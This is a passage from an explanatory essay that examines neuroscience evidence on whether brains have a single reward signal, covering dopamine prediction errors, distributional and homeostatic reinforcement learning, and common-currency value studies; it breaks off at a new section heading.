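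The burst at the cue could likewise carry either the prediction of reward or the error caused by a sudden rise in that prediction. Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) tested these possibilities in *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*. If the burst carried the prediction, suppressing it would leave the later reward unexpected, and the rat should then learn about a new cue that blocking would normally stop it learning about. If the burst was an error, blocking should still occur, but the rat should no longer learn that an earlier cue predicts this one. When they suppressed dopamine activity at the start of the cue, blocking was unaffected but the rats failed to learn about the earlier cue, as expected if the burst was an error. The cue's value must therefore be stored or signalled somewhere else.

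### Neurons that make different predictions

In the 1997 account, most dopamine neurons behaved alike and their fibres reached large areas of the brain, which was consistent with their broadcasting a single error. But Schultz and colleagues doubted that a single number would be enough outside simple tasks. An animal that cannot tell which event produced an error might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. They suggested that other brain structures identify the reward while dopamine provides the teaching signal.

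Later recordings found much more variety, although some of it came from how researchers designed their experiments. In some studies, 35 to 65 per cent of dopamine neurons fired in response to cues for unpleasant events, while fewer than 15 per cent responded to unexpected puffs of air. Schultz argues that many of these neurons respond briefly to a cue because it resembles one that predicts reward. When researchers replaced the visual cue for reward with a sound but kept the visual cue for the unpleasant event, the share of neurons responding to the unpleasant cue fell from 65 per cent to below 15 per cent. The brief initial burst occurs before the brain has identified the stimulus, and a later part of the response reflects the stimulus's value. This explains many of the responses to unpleasant cues, but a small group of neurons seems to respond to unpleasant events themselves.

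Dopamine neurons also differ in how much reward it takes to make them fire above their normal rate, and mistaken identity does not explain this difference. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. If all the neurons shared one prediction, they should switch from pausing to firing at about the same amount. Instead, some switched between the two smallest amounts and others between the two largest. When a mouse received 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their normal rate and 10 fired significantly below it.

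The differences were consistent. When Dabney and colleagues split each neuron's trials into two random halves, the switching point in one half predicted the switching point in the other. They also found neurons with opposite responses in the same mouse.

They explain this with distributional reinforcement learning, in which a learner keeps several predictions for the same situation. Each prediction gives different weights to positive and negative errors. Suppose a reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A channel that adjusts its prediction V by 0.3 times each positive error and 0.1 times each negative error stops changing, on average, when

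0.3 × (1 − V) = 0.1 × V

This gives V = 0.75. A channel with the weights reversed settles at 0.25. If the mouse then receives an unusual reward of 0.5, the error is −0.25 in one channel and +0.25 in the other. The neurons respond in opposite ways to the same reward because they compare it with different predictions. Together, many such channels can represent the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average.

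This explanation also predicts higher switching points in neurons that respond more strongly to positive errors than to negative ones, and Dabney and colleagues found this relationship. They also used the neurons' responses to reconstruct the approximate shape of the distribution of rewards, including several of its peaks.

In a second task, different smells indicated a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of reward. Of 31 neurons, 10 responded to the 50 per cent cue as though the chance of reward were higher, and 9 as though it were lower. About three neurons would look unusual in either direction by chance alone.

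*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports similarly varied predictions, linked to the same kind of asymmetry, in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex. The source of the asymmetry is less clear. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* (2022) shows that it could arise without different learning rates if neurons respond to reward on different curved scales.

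The findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that every dopamine neuron signals the same error, but they fit easily with a single reward. In Dabney and colleagues' equation, every channel receives the same reward r, and only the predictions differ. Averaging the neurons' responses would hide most of the variety, which helps explain why the single-error account fitted earlier results so well.

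### Neurons that respond to features of a task

Simple tasks with a cue and a reward give neurons few opportunities to respond differently from one another. Researchers therefore imaged dopamine neurons while mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze. Towers appeared on the left and right, and a mouse earned a reward if it turned towards the side where more towers had appeared.

While the mice ran, some neurons responded to towers on one side, and others to the mouse's position or the direction it was facing. Their responses to the reward were much more alike. The classic account doesn't easily explain this difference, because one shared error should produce similar responses throughout the trial.

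Some of the same researchers later proposed a feature-specific error model. In this model, the animal represents its situation as a list of features, such as its position and the towers it has seen on each side. Each feature has a weight, and the total value is the sum of the weighted features. Each dopamine neuron receives information about only some of the features, so it computes the error for its own part of the total. Each neuron receives an equal share of the reward.

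For example, suppose neuron A covers the evidence for turning right and neuron B the evidence for turning left, with no discounting. Another tower on the right raises A's part of the value from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers B's from 0.3 to 0.2. If a reward of 1 then arrives, each neuron receives half of it and subtracts its part of the value.

| Event | Error in A | Error in B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tower appears on the right | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
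| The reward arrives | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| No reward arrives | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The neurons respond in opposite directions to the tower, but each neuron's response is 0.5 higher when the reward arrives than when it does not. The last column is the ordinary TD error for the total value. If dopamine from different neurons mixes in the striatum, the animal learns exactly as it would from a single broadcast error.

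The model also predicts that a neuron responding to towers on the right should respond more strongly when the right side is already ahead than when it is behind. A tower on the leading side makes a correct choice more likely, so it should produce a larger prediction error. When the researchers reanalysed the recordings from mice, they found this difference in the neurons that responded to towers.

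A defender of a single reward can therefore accept all these varied responses. Dopamine could also still broadcast a single error, as the sum of many partial errors, to the extent that dopamine from different neurons mixes. Each fibre branches widely and dopamine spreads beyond its release points, which favours mixing, but the connections that carry information to and from dopamine neurons are partly separate. If the signals stay apart, different parts of the striatum learn from different errors.

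A similar choice arises for predictions that give more weight to good or bad outcomes. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (2025) compares learners that compute one error from the combined predictions with learners that compute a separate error for each prediction. Both kinds of learner can receive the same reward.

### Errors about actions

Some dopamine signals do not seem to depend on reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to choose a left or right port depending on whether most of the tones in a burst were low or high. They used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine release in two parts of the striatum.

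In the ventral striatum of mice, dopamine rose with reward and fell when an expected reward did not arrive. In the tail of the striatum, its rear part, dopamine rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, and barely changed with the outcome. Mice learned more slowly and reached a lower best performance when the dopamine neurons supplying this rear part were destroyed before training.

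Greenstreet and colleagues argue that dopamine in the tail of the striatum carries an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If a mouse goes left after a low sound, and the sound predicted this with a strength of 0.2, the error is 0.8. After many repetitions, the prediction might reach 0.9, leaving an error of 0.1. The error strengthens the connection between the sound and the action, regardless of any reward that follows.

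Several findings support this account:

| Change in the task | Dopamine in the tail | Dopamine in the ventral striatum |
|---|---|---|
| Mice learn the task | Response to movement shrinks | Response to the cue grows |
| Mouse repeats its last choice for the same sound | Smaller response to movement | Larger response to the cue |
| White noise replaces a familiar sound | Larger response to movement | Smaller response to the cue |
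| Reward is larger or smaller than expected | No significant change | Changes as a reward prediction error would |

Changes in speed and turning did not explain why the dopamine response in the tail of the striatum shrank with training. When Greenstreet and colleagues stimulated dopamine release there as mice acted in response to a sound, the mice developed a bias towards the action they had taken. Stimulating release at the time of the outcome produced no bias, and neither did stimulation in the ventral striatum.

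The earlier paper *Nigrostriatal dopamine pathway regulates auditory discrimination behavior* (2022) found that dopamine in this area responded to the tones themselves, and more strongly when the tones gave weaker evidence about the correct choice. But Greenstreet and colleagues found no significant response to sounds that mice heard while exploring freely or returning to the centre port. Ambiguous tones also make the next action harder to predict, so an action prediction error could account for part of the earlier result. Both studies conclude that the signal is not a reward prediction error.

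A single broadcast reward prediction error cannot explain this finding, because changing the reward leaves the signal in the tail almost unchanged. The finding is still compatible with a single reward, because that reward determines which behaviour is successful. Action prediction errors would strengthen a bad habit as readily as a good one, and Greenstreet and colleagues' computer models could not learn to seek reward from them alone. Reward prediction errors first make the rewarded action more common, and action prediction errors then help make it stable. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way brain learns*, the senior author, Marcus Stephenson-Jones, suggests that such habits may free the brain to make value-based decisions about other things.

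### Errors about events that have no value

A more radical proposal is that dopamine carries a generalised prediction error, which covers unexpected sights, sounds and tastes as well as unexpected rewards. Much of the evidence comes from sensory preconditioning. A rat first hears a click followed by a tone, with no reward. It later learns that the tone predicts food. When the rat hears the click again, it looks for food, even though the click was never paired with food.

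A TD learner that stores only values learns nothing in the first stage. The reward is 0 and the tone has no value yet, so the error is 0 and the click's value stays at 0. A learner that predicts events has an error of 1 for the unexpected tone, and can learn that the click leads to it. Once the tone predicts food, this learner can combine the two associations. An ordinary reward prediction error would be one part of this broader error signal.

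Recordings support part of this proposal. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* (Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum, 2016) reports that dopamine neurons in rats responded to cues whose value the animals could only have inferred. On its own, this shows that the brain uses knowledge of the world to predict reward, which is compatible with dopamine signalling a reward prediction error. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) also measured dopamine during the first stage. In two parts of the striatum, dopamine release tracked errors in predicting neutral cues, and later errors in predicting reward.

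Interventions suggest that animals use such signals to learn. In 2017, Chang, Gardner and colleagues changed the flavour, but not the value, of a reward that rats expected. Rats normally learn from this surprise, but they did not when the researchers suppressed the accompanying dopamine activity. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned about cues, with and without reward. The rats learned which events followed the cues, but the cues did not acquire value of their own.

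This offers another interpretation of the flashing-light experiment. The stimulation may have helped the rats learn that the light led to sucrose without making the light itself valuable, and the rats may then have gone to the port to look for the sucrose. This interpretation would also fit the rats' failure to prefer the flavour paired with stimulation. The original experiment measured only time at the port, which cannot distinguish an expectation of sucrose from a general increase in value.

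Defenders of reward prediction errors could reply that surprise is rewarding. Dopamine neurons respond to new stimuli for the first few presentations, and a small bonus for novelty would create a positive error when the tone first follows the click. The bonus would explain why dopamine rises, but not why the rat learns about the tone in particular. If the click only gained value, the rat would have no reason to look for food after hearing it.

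A single number has the same limitation. A learner that receives an error of 1 can infer that something unexpected happened, but not whether it was a tone or a new flavour. Other brain areas could supply that information while dopamine controls when learning takes place. Alternatively, the pattern across many dopamine neurons could identify the event, as Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues propose in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (2019).

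When Schultz reviewed the field in 2013, he knew of no evidence that dopamine helped animals learn a model of the world. The later experiments provide such evidence, but Geoffrey Schoenbaum co-authored most of them, so replication by independent groups would be valuable. The experiments also reduce the role of reward in explaining dopamine. An error in predicting a neutral tone doesn't require a reward, so finding many such errors is no reason to think the animal has many rewards.

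### Different dopamine signals for different circuits

Byrnes suggests in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* that researchers should expect dopamine signals to vary because different circuits have different jobs. He starts from the many parallel loops that connect the cortex, the striatum and other regions, and proposes three types of training.

Some loops would learn from a general reward, which is positive for good food and negative for an electric shock. Others would also learn by reinforcement, but from a narrower reward suited to one subsystem. A third type would use supervised learning, in which a signal indicates what the circuit's output should have been. For example, a loop in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional reactions, could learn when to flinch. If something hits an animal that did not flinch, the signal would indicate that it should have flinched, rather than give its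 behaviour a low score.

Byrnes also thinks that a supervised loop learns to predict upcoming reward, and that the brain subtracts this prediction from the actual reward to get the prediction error. On his view, no part of the brain needs to run TD learning as Sutton formulated it.

The proposal is a useful way to organise the variety, but it is not an established account of the anatomy. Byrnes described it as an exploration of ideas. In January 2023 he added a note saying that the article had important errors and that his later work had revised much of it, though he still thought much of the broad picture was correct.

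His three types of loop have different consequences for the reward hypothesis. A supervised signal for flinching needs no reward, so it adds to the variety of reinforcement without adding a second reward. A loop with its own narrow reward could learn to favour behaviour that the general reward does not. If such loops exist, the brain has more than one reward signal, even if a theorist could still describe the whole animal as maximising some combined total. To establish this, researchers would have to show that the circuits receive different rewards, not just that their dopamine signals differ.

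### One reward can feed many errors

A learner with one reward and many reinforcement signals is easy to build. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) models an agent as a collection of small learners, each with its own discount factor and value estimates. They can all receive the same reward and still compute different errors, because they discount delayed rewards at different rates.

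This arrangement can also explain why a reward loses value quickly over the first few seconds of delay and more slowly after that, which a single discount factor cannot. Schultz describes monkeys for which a reward lost 25 per cent of its value when they had to wait 4 seconds instead of 2, and 75 per cent when they had to wait 16. If its value had kept falling by a quarter every 2 seconds, the reward would have lost 87 per cent at 16 seconds. Dopamine responses to the cues fell with delay in a similar way.

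Suppose an agent averages the values of two learners, one with a discount factor of 0.5 per step and the other with 0.9. Delaying an immediate reward by one step then reduces its value by 30 per cent, but delaying a reward from 10 steps to 11 reduces its value by only about 10 per cent. The agent is less impatient about distant rewards, although each learner discounts at a constant rate and both receive the same reward.

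Varied dopamine signals alone therefore do not show whether reward is single or plural. An error of −2 could come from a reward of 5 and a prediction of 7, or from a reward of 3 and a prediction of 5. If one neuron pauses and another fires when a mouse drinks 5 microlitres of liquid, we cannot tell from the recording alone whether the neurons received different rewards or only different predictions.

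## The many signals behind reward in the brain

Recordings of dopamine neurons do not settle whether a brain has a single reward signal. Sutton and Barto think it probably doesn't have one. In their chapter on neuroscience, they describe the reward R as an abstraction that summarises the overall effect of many neural signals. These signals come from many brain systems that respond to how good or bad a sensation or bodily state is.

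On this view, an animal's reward depends on many inputs, and no single place in the brain combines them into one number. A theorist can still learn something by treating them as one number.

There is plenty of evidence that reward has many inputs, but it does not show that the brain never combines them. A town's total spending on food also depends on thousands of purchases. An economist may find that total useful even if nobody in the town ever works it out, but a pile of receipts doesn't show that nobody has.

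### Signals from the mouth, the gut and the blood

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then switched off the green key and added a yellow one. Pecking the yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and the same amount directly into the stomach in the other. The first group soon moved to the yellow key and pecked it until they had drunk enough. The second group showed no interest in it, although the water would have met the same need.

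Water in the mouth made the animals learn which key to peck, but water in the stomach still affected when they stopped working. They stopped after the same total amount, however the experimenters divided it between the mouth and the stomach. Similarly, food injected into a vein is not rewarding, while saccharin is rewarding even though it has no calories.

Hunger can affect dopamine neurons by several chemical routes. Three hormones act on these neurons directly. Ghrelin, which reflects hunger, excites them, while leptin, which reflects the body's fat, and insulin, which reflects its carbohydrate, inhibit them. Hormones also act on the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps to regulate the body. Some neurons there release orexin, which excites dopamine neurons.

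Different needs also seem to depend on partly different circuits. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, changed how much water animals drank but not their appetite for salt. So not all reward can depend on dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine may still affect salt appetite elsewhere in the brain, since dopamine neurons responded to the taste of salt according to how much sodium the animals needed.

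### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin propose a formula for combining the body's needs into one reward. They describe the body by a list of quantities, such as glucose and temperature, each with an ideal level. The drive, D, measures how far the whole list is from these levels. The reward for an event is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

To calculate the drive, they raise each deviation to a power n, add the results and take the m-th root. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive is the square root of the summed fourth powers. An animal that is 3 units short of food and 1 unit short of water then has a drive of

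D = √(3⁴ + 1⁴) = √82 = 9.06

A meal that reduces the food deficit to 2 lowers the drive to √17, or 4.12, so the reward is 4.93. The same meal is worth much less to an animal with smaller needs:

| Food and water deficits before the meal | Deficits after the meal | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 4.93 |
| 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2.71 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.41 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 unit too much food, and 1 | −0.41 |
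| 3 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2.88 |

The formula reproduces several facts about animals. Food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and one need reduces the reward for meeting another, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. In the table, greater thirst reduces the reward for the first meal from 4.93 to 2.88. The formula also produces risk aversion. An animal with deficits of 3 and 1 gets a reward of 4.93 from one certain meal, but an average of 3.82 from an even chance of two meals or none. Keramati and Gutkin obtain all these effects when n is greater than m and m is greater than 1.

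The reward is therefore a single number, but it is not the sum of a food reward and a water reward, because the value of food depends on thirst. Calling R a summary of many signals does not require assuming that the signals simply add up.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that seeking this reward and keeping the body stable are the same objective, provided that the animal discounts the future. In discrete steps, with a discount factor γ below 1 and bounded drives, the return from a starting drive of D₀ is

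(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Collecting the terms for each drive gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change D₀, so it maximises its return by minimising the discounted sum of its later drives. For example, one course of action might take the drive from 4 to 0 and keep it there, while another takes it from 4 to 9, holds it there for a step and then brings it to 0. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 4 and 2.29. Without discounting, both would be 4, and the animal would have no reason to avoid the dangerous detour.

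The result depends on the absence of the discount factor γ from the reward formula. The reward closely resembles a potential-based shaping bonus, with minus the drive as the potential. If the reward were D(before) − γD(after), it would be exactly such a bonus. Every course of action would then have the same return, D₀, so the reward would give the animal no guidance.

Keramati and Gutkin explain the yellow key experiment by assuming that the brain calculates reward from an estimate of what food or water will do for the body. The estimate comes from taste and other sensations in the mouth, so water that bypasses the mouth produces no reward. Saccharin is attractive because its taste makes the brain overestimate what it will do for the body.

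The model explains overeating less well. Very palatable food remains attractive to animals that have had enough, so Keramati and Gutkin add a term for palatability that does not depend on need. With this term, their simulated agent eats past its ideal level. But the term amounts to a second source of reward, which weakens the claim that reward is the fall in drive.

The model is good evidence that one number can usefully summarise many needs, but it provides less evidence about whether the brain calculates that number, or where. Hormones that reflect hunger affect dopamine neurons, but they could do so without any neuron computing the total drive.

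### A cue that changes value at once

Rats avoid strong salt when they have enough sodium and seek it when they are short of sodium. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes experiments that used this reversal to test what rats learn about cues. In some, rats first tasted salt mixed with something bitter or sour. When they later became short of sodium, they sought out and drank the bitter or sour liquid even without salt in it, and even if they had never tasted salt while short of sodium. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported that a cue for a repellent salty taste became attractive the first time rats encountered it while short of sodium.

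A learner that stored only a value for the cue would not behave like this. Its experience of the cue was bad, so the stored value would stay negative until the learner had tasted salt in its new state. Scaling up that value to reflect greater need would make it more negative. The rats must have learned something about what the cue predicted and combined it with their current need for sodium.

The formula for drive shows how this could work. For an animal with the right amount of sodium and a water deficit of 1, an extra unit of sodium gives a reward of −0.41. If the same animal is 3 units short of sodium, the reward is 4.93. An animal that knows the cue leads to salt and can detect its own need could work out the new reward without tasting the salt. The experiments are therefore evidence against a fixed reward for each taste, but they don't show that the animal has more than one reward at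 a time.

### Liking, wanting and learning

Berridge and Terry Robinson divide what people call reward into three components. Liking is the pleasure of having something, wanting is the motivation to get it, and learning is the change it produces. *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* describes these components as separable but connected.

Their theory of wanting, incentive salience, draws on work by the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Bindra thought that cues take on some of the motivating power of the rewards they predict. Toates added that this power depends on the state of the body, so the smell of food attracts a hungry person more than someone who has just eaten.

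Wanting can occur without much liking. In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2025) imagines a man who loved a certain chocolate bar as a child. When he unwraps one as an adult, his mouth waters, but he finds it far too sweet. Evidence from depression suggests a similar separation. In *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022) report that people with depression do not reliably rate sugar solutions as less pleasant than other people do, but are less willing to work for rewards.

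These findings show that the everyday word "reward" covers several processes in the brain. They are weaker evidence for several reward signals in Sutton and Barto's sense, because reinforcement learning already has separate terms for many of these processes. Liking is closest to the reward signal, wanting resembles a value or a tendency to act, and the signal that drives learning is the reinforcement signal. An agent with a single reward signal could want a chocolate bar more than it liked eating it, because it had overestimated the reward.

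Matching R to a process in the brain is harder when someone keeps seeking a drug that she no longer enjoys. She is repeatedly making a mistake if her reward is what she likes, but succeeding if it is whatever she works to obtain. The theorist has to decide which process R summarises before asking whether the drug user maximises it.

### Evidence for a common scale

The best evidence that the brain combines different goods on one scale comes from studies of choice. In a study published in 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between juices. Some neurons responded to the value of one juice on offer, others to which juice the monkey chose, and others to the value of the chosen juice.

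Suppose a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and two drops of apple juice. A neuron that encodes the value of the chosen juice should respond equally to either, although they differ in taste and volume. The neurons' responses in the 2006 study followed the monkeys' preferences. When the relative value of two juices differed between sessions, the relative strength of the responses to them differed too. McDannald, Esber and colleagues (2014) had suggested that apparent value signals might instead reflect features of the rewards, but in a correction they acknowledged this result as the most powerful argument against that interpretation of the monkey study.

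Brain imaging in people gives similar results. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reviews studies in which activity in the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, reflected the value of money, tastes, smells, attractive faces and natural scenes. Activity in part of the prefrontal area also tracked the rate at which people would trade money for a look at an attractive face. In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) offered people lotteries that they either saw or heard. A program trained to read value from prefrontal activity during one kind of lottery could also read it during the other. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher had argued in 2012 that such findings reveal a common neural currency for choice.

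*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) adds a more theoretical argument. Without a common scale, an animal would have to store the trade-offs between goods some other way, such as a separate exchange rate for each pair. For ten goods, that would take 45 numbers, whereas a common scale needs only ten. This is a good reason for a brain to use a common scale, but it doesn't show that brains do.

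A neuron's firing rate also does not always represent value on a fixed scale. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that orbitofrontal neurons adjust to the range of values on offer. If a neuron fires 10 times a second for an offer worth 5 when the best possible offer is worth 10, it may fire only 5 times a second for the same offer when the best is worth 20. An experimenter who saw only the firing rate could not tell how much the offer was worth. The monkeys' preferences did not change with the range, so something later in the circuit must correct for the adjustment.

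It is also unclear whether choice depends on one region. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) silenced the lateral part of the orbitofrontal cortex, and the relative values implied by the mice's choices became erratic. But in another study, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silencing the medial part had no effect on such choices. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals do not need the orbitofrontal cortex to choose between options whose value they have experienced directly. They favour the view that it represents the structure of a task, from which an animal can predict value and other things. Researchers have also found value signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the thalamus.

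A value signal reflects what the animal expects to gain from an option, so even a perfect one would not be a reward signal. The brain might calculate that expectation from separate rewards for food, water and warmth. Evidence of a common scale when an animal chooses therefore supports the idea that the brain combines different goods somewhere, but it may be combining predictions of reward.

### Whether the brain represents value at all

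*The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) challenges the assumption that the brain has neurons or regions whose function is to represent value. Many neurons change their activity as value changes, but this does not show that their function is to represent value. A neuron involved in attention, for instance, might respond more strongly to a better offer because the animal attends more to that offer.

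They also argue that an animal could make good choices without calculating values. Policy-gradient methods, for example, directly adjust the tendency to take each action. In rock, paper, scissors, a learner might end up choosing each move a third of the time. That fraction specifies how often to make the move, and the learner can follow it without calculating how good the move is. Rules of thumb can also settle a choice between different goods. A person might rule out every flat above her budget, then every flat without a garden, until only one is left.

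Sripada replies that a policy-gradient learner still relies on a common scale while it learns. Each adjustment depends on the total reward that followed an action, whether it came from food or safety. He makes a similar point about rules of thumb, since people seem to choose between them partly by learning how well each has worked. He concedes that someone following such a rule does not directly compare the overall values of the options.

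Sripada convincingly replies that a policy gradient algorithm still needs a reward even though it stores no values, but this shifts the dispute from stored values to reward. Hayden and Niv's argument against stored values could succeed completely without showing that the brain lacks a single reward signal. Sripada's reply doesn't show that the brain has one either, only that an animal using this algorithm would need one. Whether animals learn this way is an empirical question.

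Sripada also distinguishes value as a formal summary of preferences from value as a quantity that the brain uses to choose. The difference matters when choices are inconsistent. Suppose half of a group of employers choose candidate A for her good personality, and half choose B for his hard work. If a third candidate similar to A applies, A may lose about half of her support while B keeps his. No fixed set of values explains why the new candidate draws support almost entirely from A. But the brain could still compare the candidates on one scale if attention shifts between personality and work and the evidence for each candidate builds up with some randomness. A and the new candidate would then split the choices made when attention falls on personality.

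A physical scale can therefore exist in the brain of someone whose preferences can't be consistently summarized by numbers. Someone else's preferences could satisfy every axiom of expected utility even if no part of her brain contained the corresponding number. Mathematical results about which goals can be expressed as reward therefore don't settle whether brains contain such a number.

### Electrical self-stimulation

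In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work hard to stimulate their own brains electrically. Olds had noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where it had received stimulation, and he and his colleagues soon built a device that let the rat stimulate itself. Animals sometimes choose this stimulation over natural rewards, which suggests that an electrode can act directly on something that food and water normally affect through the senses.

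Rats work especially hard for stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a large tract of fibres that runs between the front and back of the brain. Since drugs that affect dopamine alter this self-stimulation, many researchers concluded that dopamine neurons were essential to it. But brief electrical pulses mostly activate other fibres in the bundle, which have a fatty coating and are easier to excite. According to a long-standing explanation, these coated fibres then activate the dopamine neurons, and this produces the reward. Rodents will also work for light that activates dopamine neurons directly, which seemed to fit this explanation.

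Pallikaras and Shizgal describe a more recent test, in which researchers varied the strength of both kinds of stimulation and how much rats had to do to earn it, and measured how hard the rats worked. They then gave the rats a drug that slows the removal of dopamine. The drug made the rats work harder for both kinds of stimulation, but it changed the two patterns of effort differently. If the electrical signal had to pass through the dopamine neurons, the changes should have matched. Shizgal and his colleagues therefore proposed the convergence model, in which the coated fibres and the dopamine neurons carry separate reward signals that meet further on, in a final common path for evaluating and seeking rewards.

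The convergence model partly supports Sutton and Barto's view, because at least two reward signals would come together in one place, and partly counts against it, because there would be more than one signal. Convergence alone is weak support. An animal has only one body and must do one thing at a time, so all the signals that affect its behaviour have to converge eventually, at the latest in its muscles. Evidence that the signals add up before the animal chooses an action would be much stronger. For example, if a rat values electrical stimulation as much as 3 drops of juice, stimulation by light as much as 4, and both together as much as 7, the two signals probably combine on a common scale.

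### Models that keep rewards separate

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) propose in *Reward Bases* that an animal learns a separate value for each type of reward, such as food and water, and combines these values only when it makes a choice, weighting them by its current needs.

Suppose an animal has learned that one path leads to 4 units of food and 1 of water, and another leads to 1 unit of food and 3 of water.

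| Current weights | First path | Second path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food 1, water 0 | 4 | 1 | First |
| Food 0, water 1 | 1 | 3 | Second |
| Food 1, water 1 | 5 | 4 | First |
| Food 1, water 2 | 6 | 7 | Second |

An animal that learned only a total for each path while it was hungry would have stored 4 for the first and 1 for the second. When it became thirsty, it would keep taking the first path until new experience changed those numbers, while the animal with separate values would change its choice at once.

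Separate values would also mean separate errors. If an animal expects a unit of food and gets an equally valuable unit of water instead, an error based on the total is 0. With separate rewards, the errors are −1 for food and +1 for water. Millidge and colleagues therefore predict that individual dopamine neurons will respond more to errors about some types of reward than others.

A single R still describes this animal well because, for any fixed policy, the weighted sum of the separate values equals the value of the weighted sum of the rewards. A theorist who knows the weights can therefore write one reward function and get the same values. The equality is less useful to the animal when its needs change a lot, because the stored values assume its old policy, and a different route might now be better than either path.

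Separate rewards can also be useful to engineers. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, a 2023 paper by Zack Dulberg and colleagues, describes agents with separate parts, or "selves", that each pursue a different need.

Whether a single number can summarise the behaviour of such an agent depends on how its parts reach a decision. Suppose that three parts, for food, water and warmth, vote between places with these scores:

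| Place | Food | Water | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. The agent's choices run in a circle, so no set of fixed values for the places can reproduce them. If the parts added their scores instead, every place would total 6 and the agent would be indifferent. Sutton and Barto's abstraction therefore works only if the brain's many signals combine in a way that makes behaviour reasonably consistent.

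Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (*Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, 2016) go further, proposing that different brain areas learn from different objectives, which may change as an animal develops. A visual area might first learn to detect faces from a crude pattern, such as two dots above a line, and later refine this ability using other signals. If they are right, the whole brain is less likely to share a single training signal. But an objective that teaches an area to recognise faces need not be one of the animal's goals, so it may not belong in the sum that R represents.

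### What would show that the number is physical

Some researchers think the evidence for physical reward signals is already good. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, accepts that reward and value are theoretical constructs, partly because the body has no sense organ for reward as it does for light. But he describes the neural signals for them as "measurable physical implementations" that confirm the constructs are valid. Pober describes a single reward system, centred on the midbrain dopamine circuit, that adds up the reward values of the objects around an animal. He acknowledges that other researchers have questioned whether this circuit computes reward.

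Schultz's argument shows that a theoretical quantity can also be physical, but not that the brain has only one signal for it. He describes several kinds of reward and value signals in different regions. Researchers would need more than a correlation to establish that one of them is the animal's reward signal.

Suppose a rat is indifferent between a food pellet, two drops of water and three seconds of warmth. A physical reward signal should be equally strong for all three. If the rat becomes thirsty, the signal for water should increase to match its new preferences. The signal should also have a definite size for each reward, because a ranking of rewards isn't enough to add them up.

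A brain signal for reward itself should stay the same when a rat learns to expect the reward. Dopamine neurons' bursts don't meet this requirement, because they largely disappear when a reward becomes predictable. A value signal in the prefrontal cortex doesn't qualify either if it appears when an animal sees an offer, before the animal has received anything.

The most demanding test would be to control the signal. If experimenters blocked it, the rat should stop learning from food, water and warmth as rewards, even though it could still taste and feel them. If they held the signal constant while replacing the pellet with something worse, the rat should learn as though nothing had changed. Any difference in learning would mean some information about reward reaches the learning system by another route. The results on salt appetite suggest that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens is not such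 a signal.

None of the signals described here is known to pass all these tests. That supports Sutton and Barto's judgement that a master signal is unlikely, but does not prove it, because researchers have rarely compared many kinds of reward in the same animal. The number might also be spread over thousands of neurons. If the learning system responded only to their combined activity, the total would be a physical quantity, but an experimenter who recorded the neurons one at a time could easily miss it.

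## Whether training by reward makes an agent pursue reward

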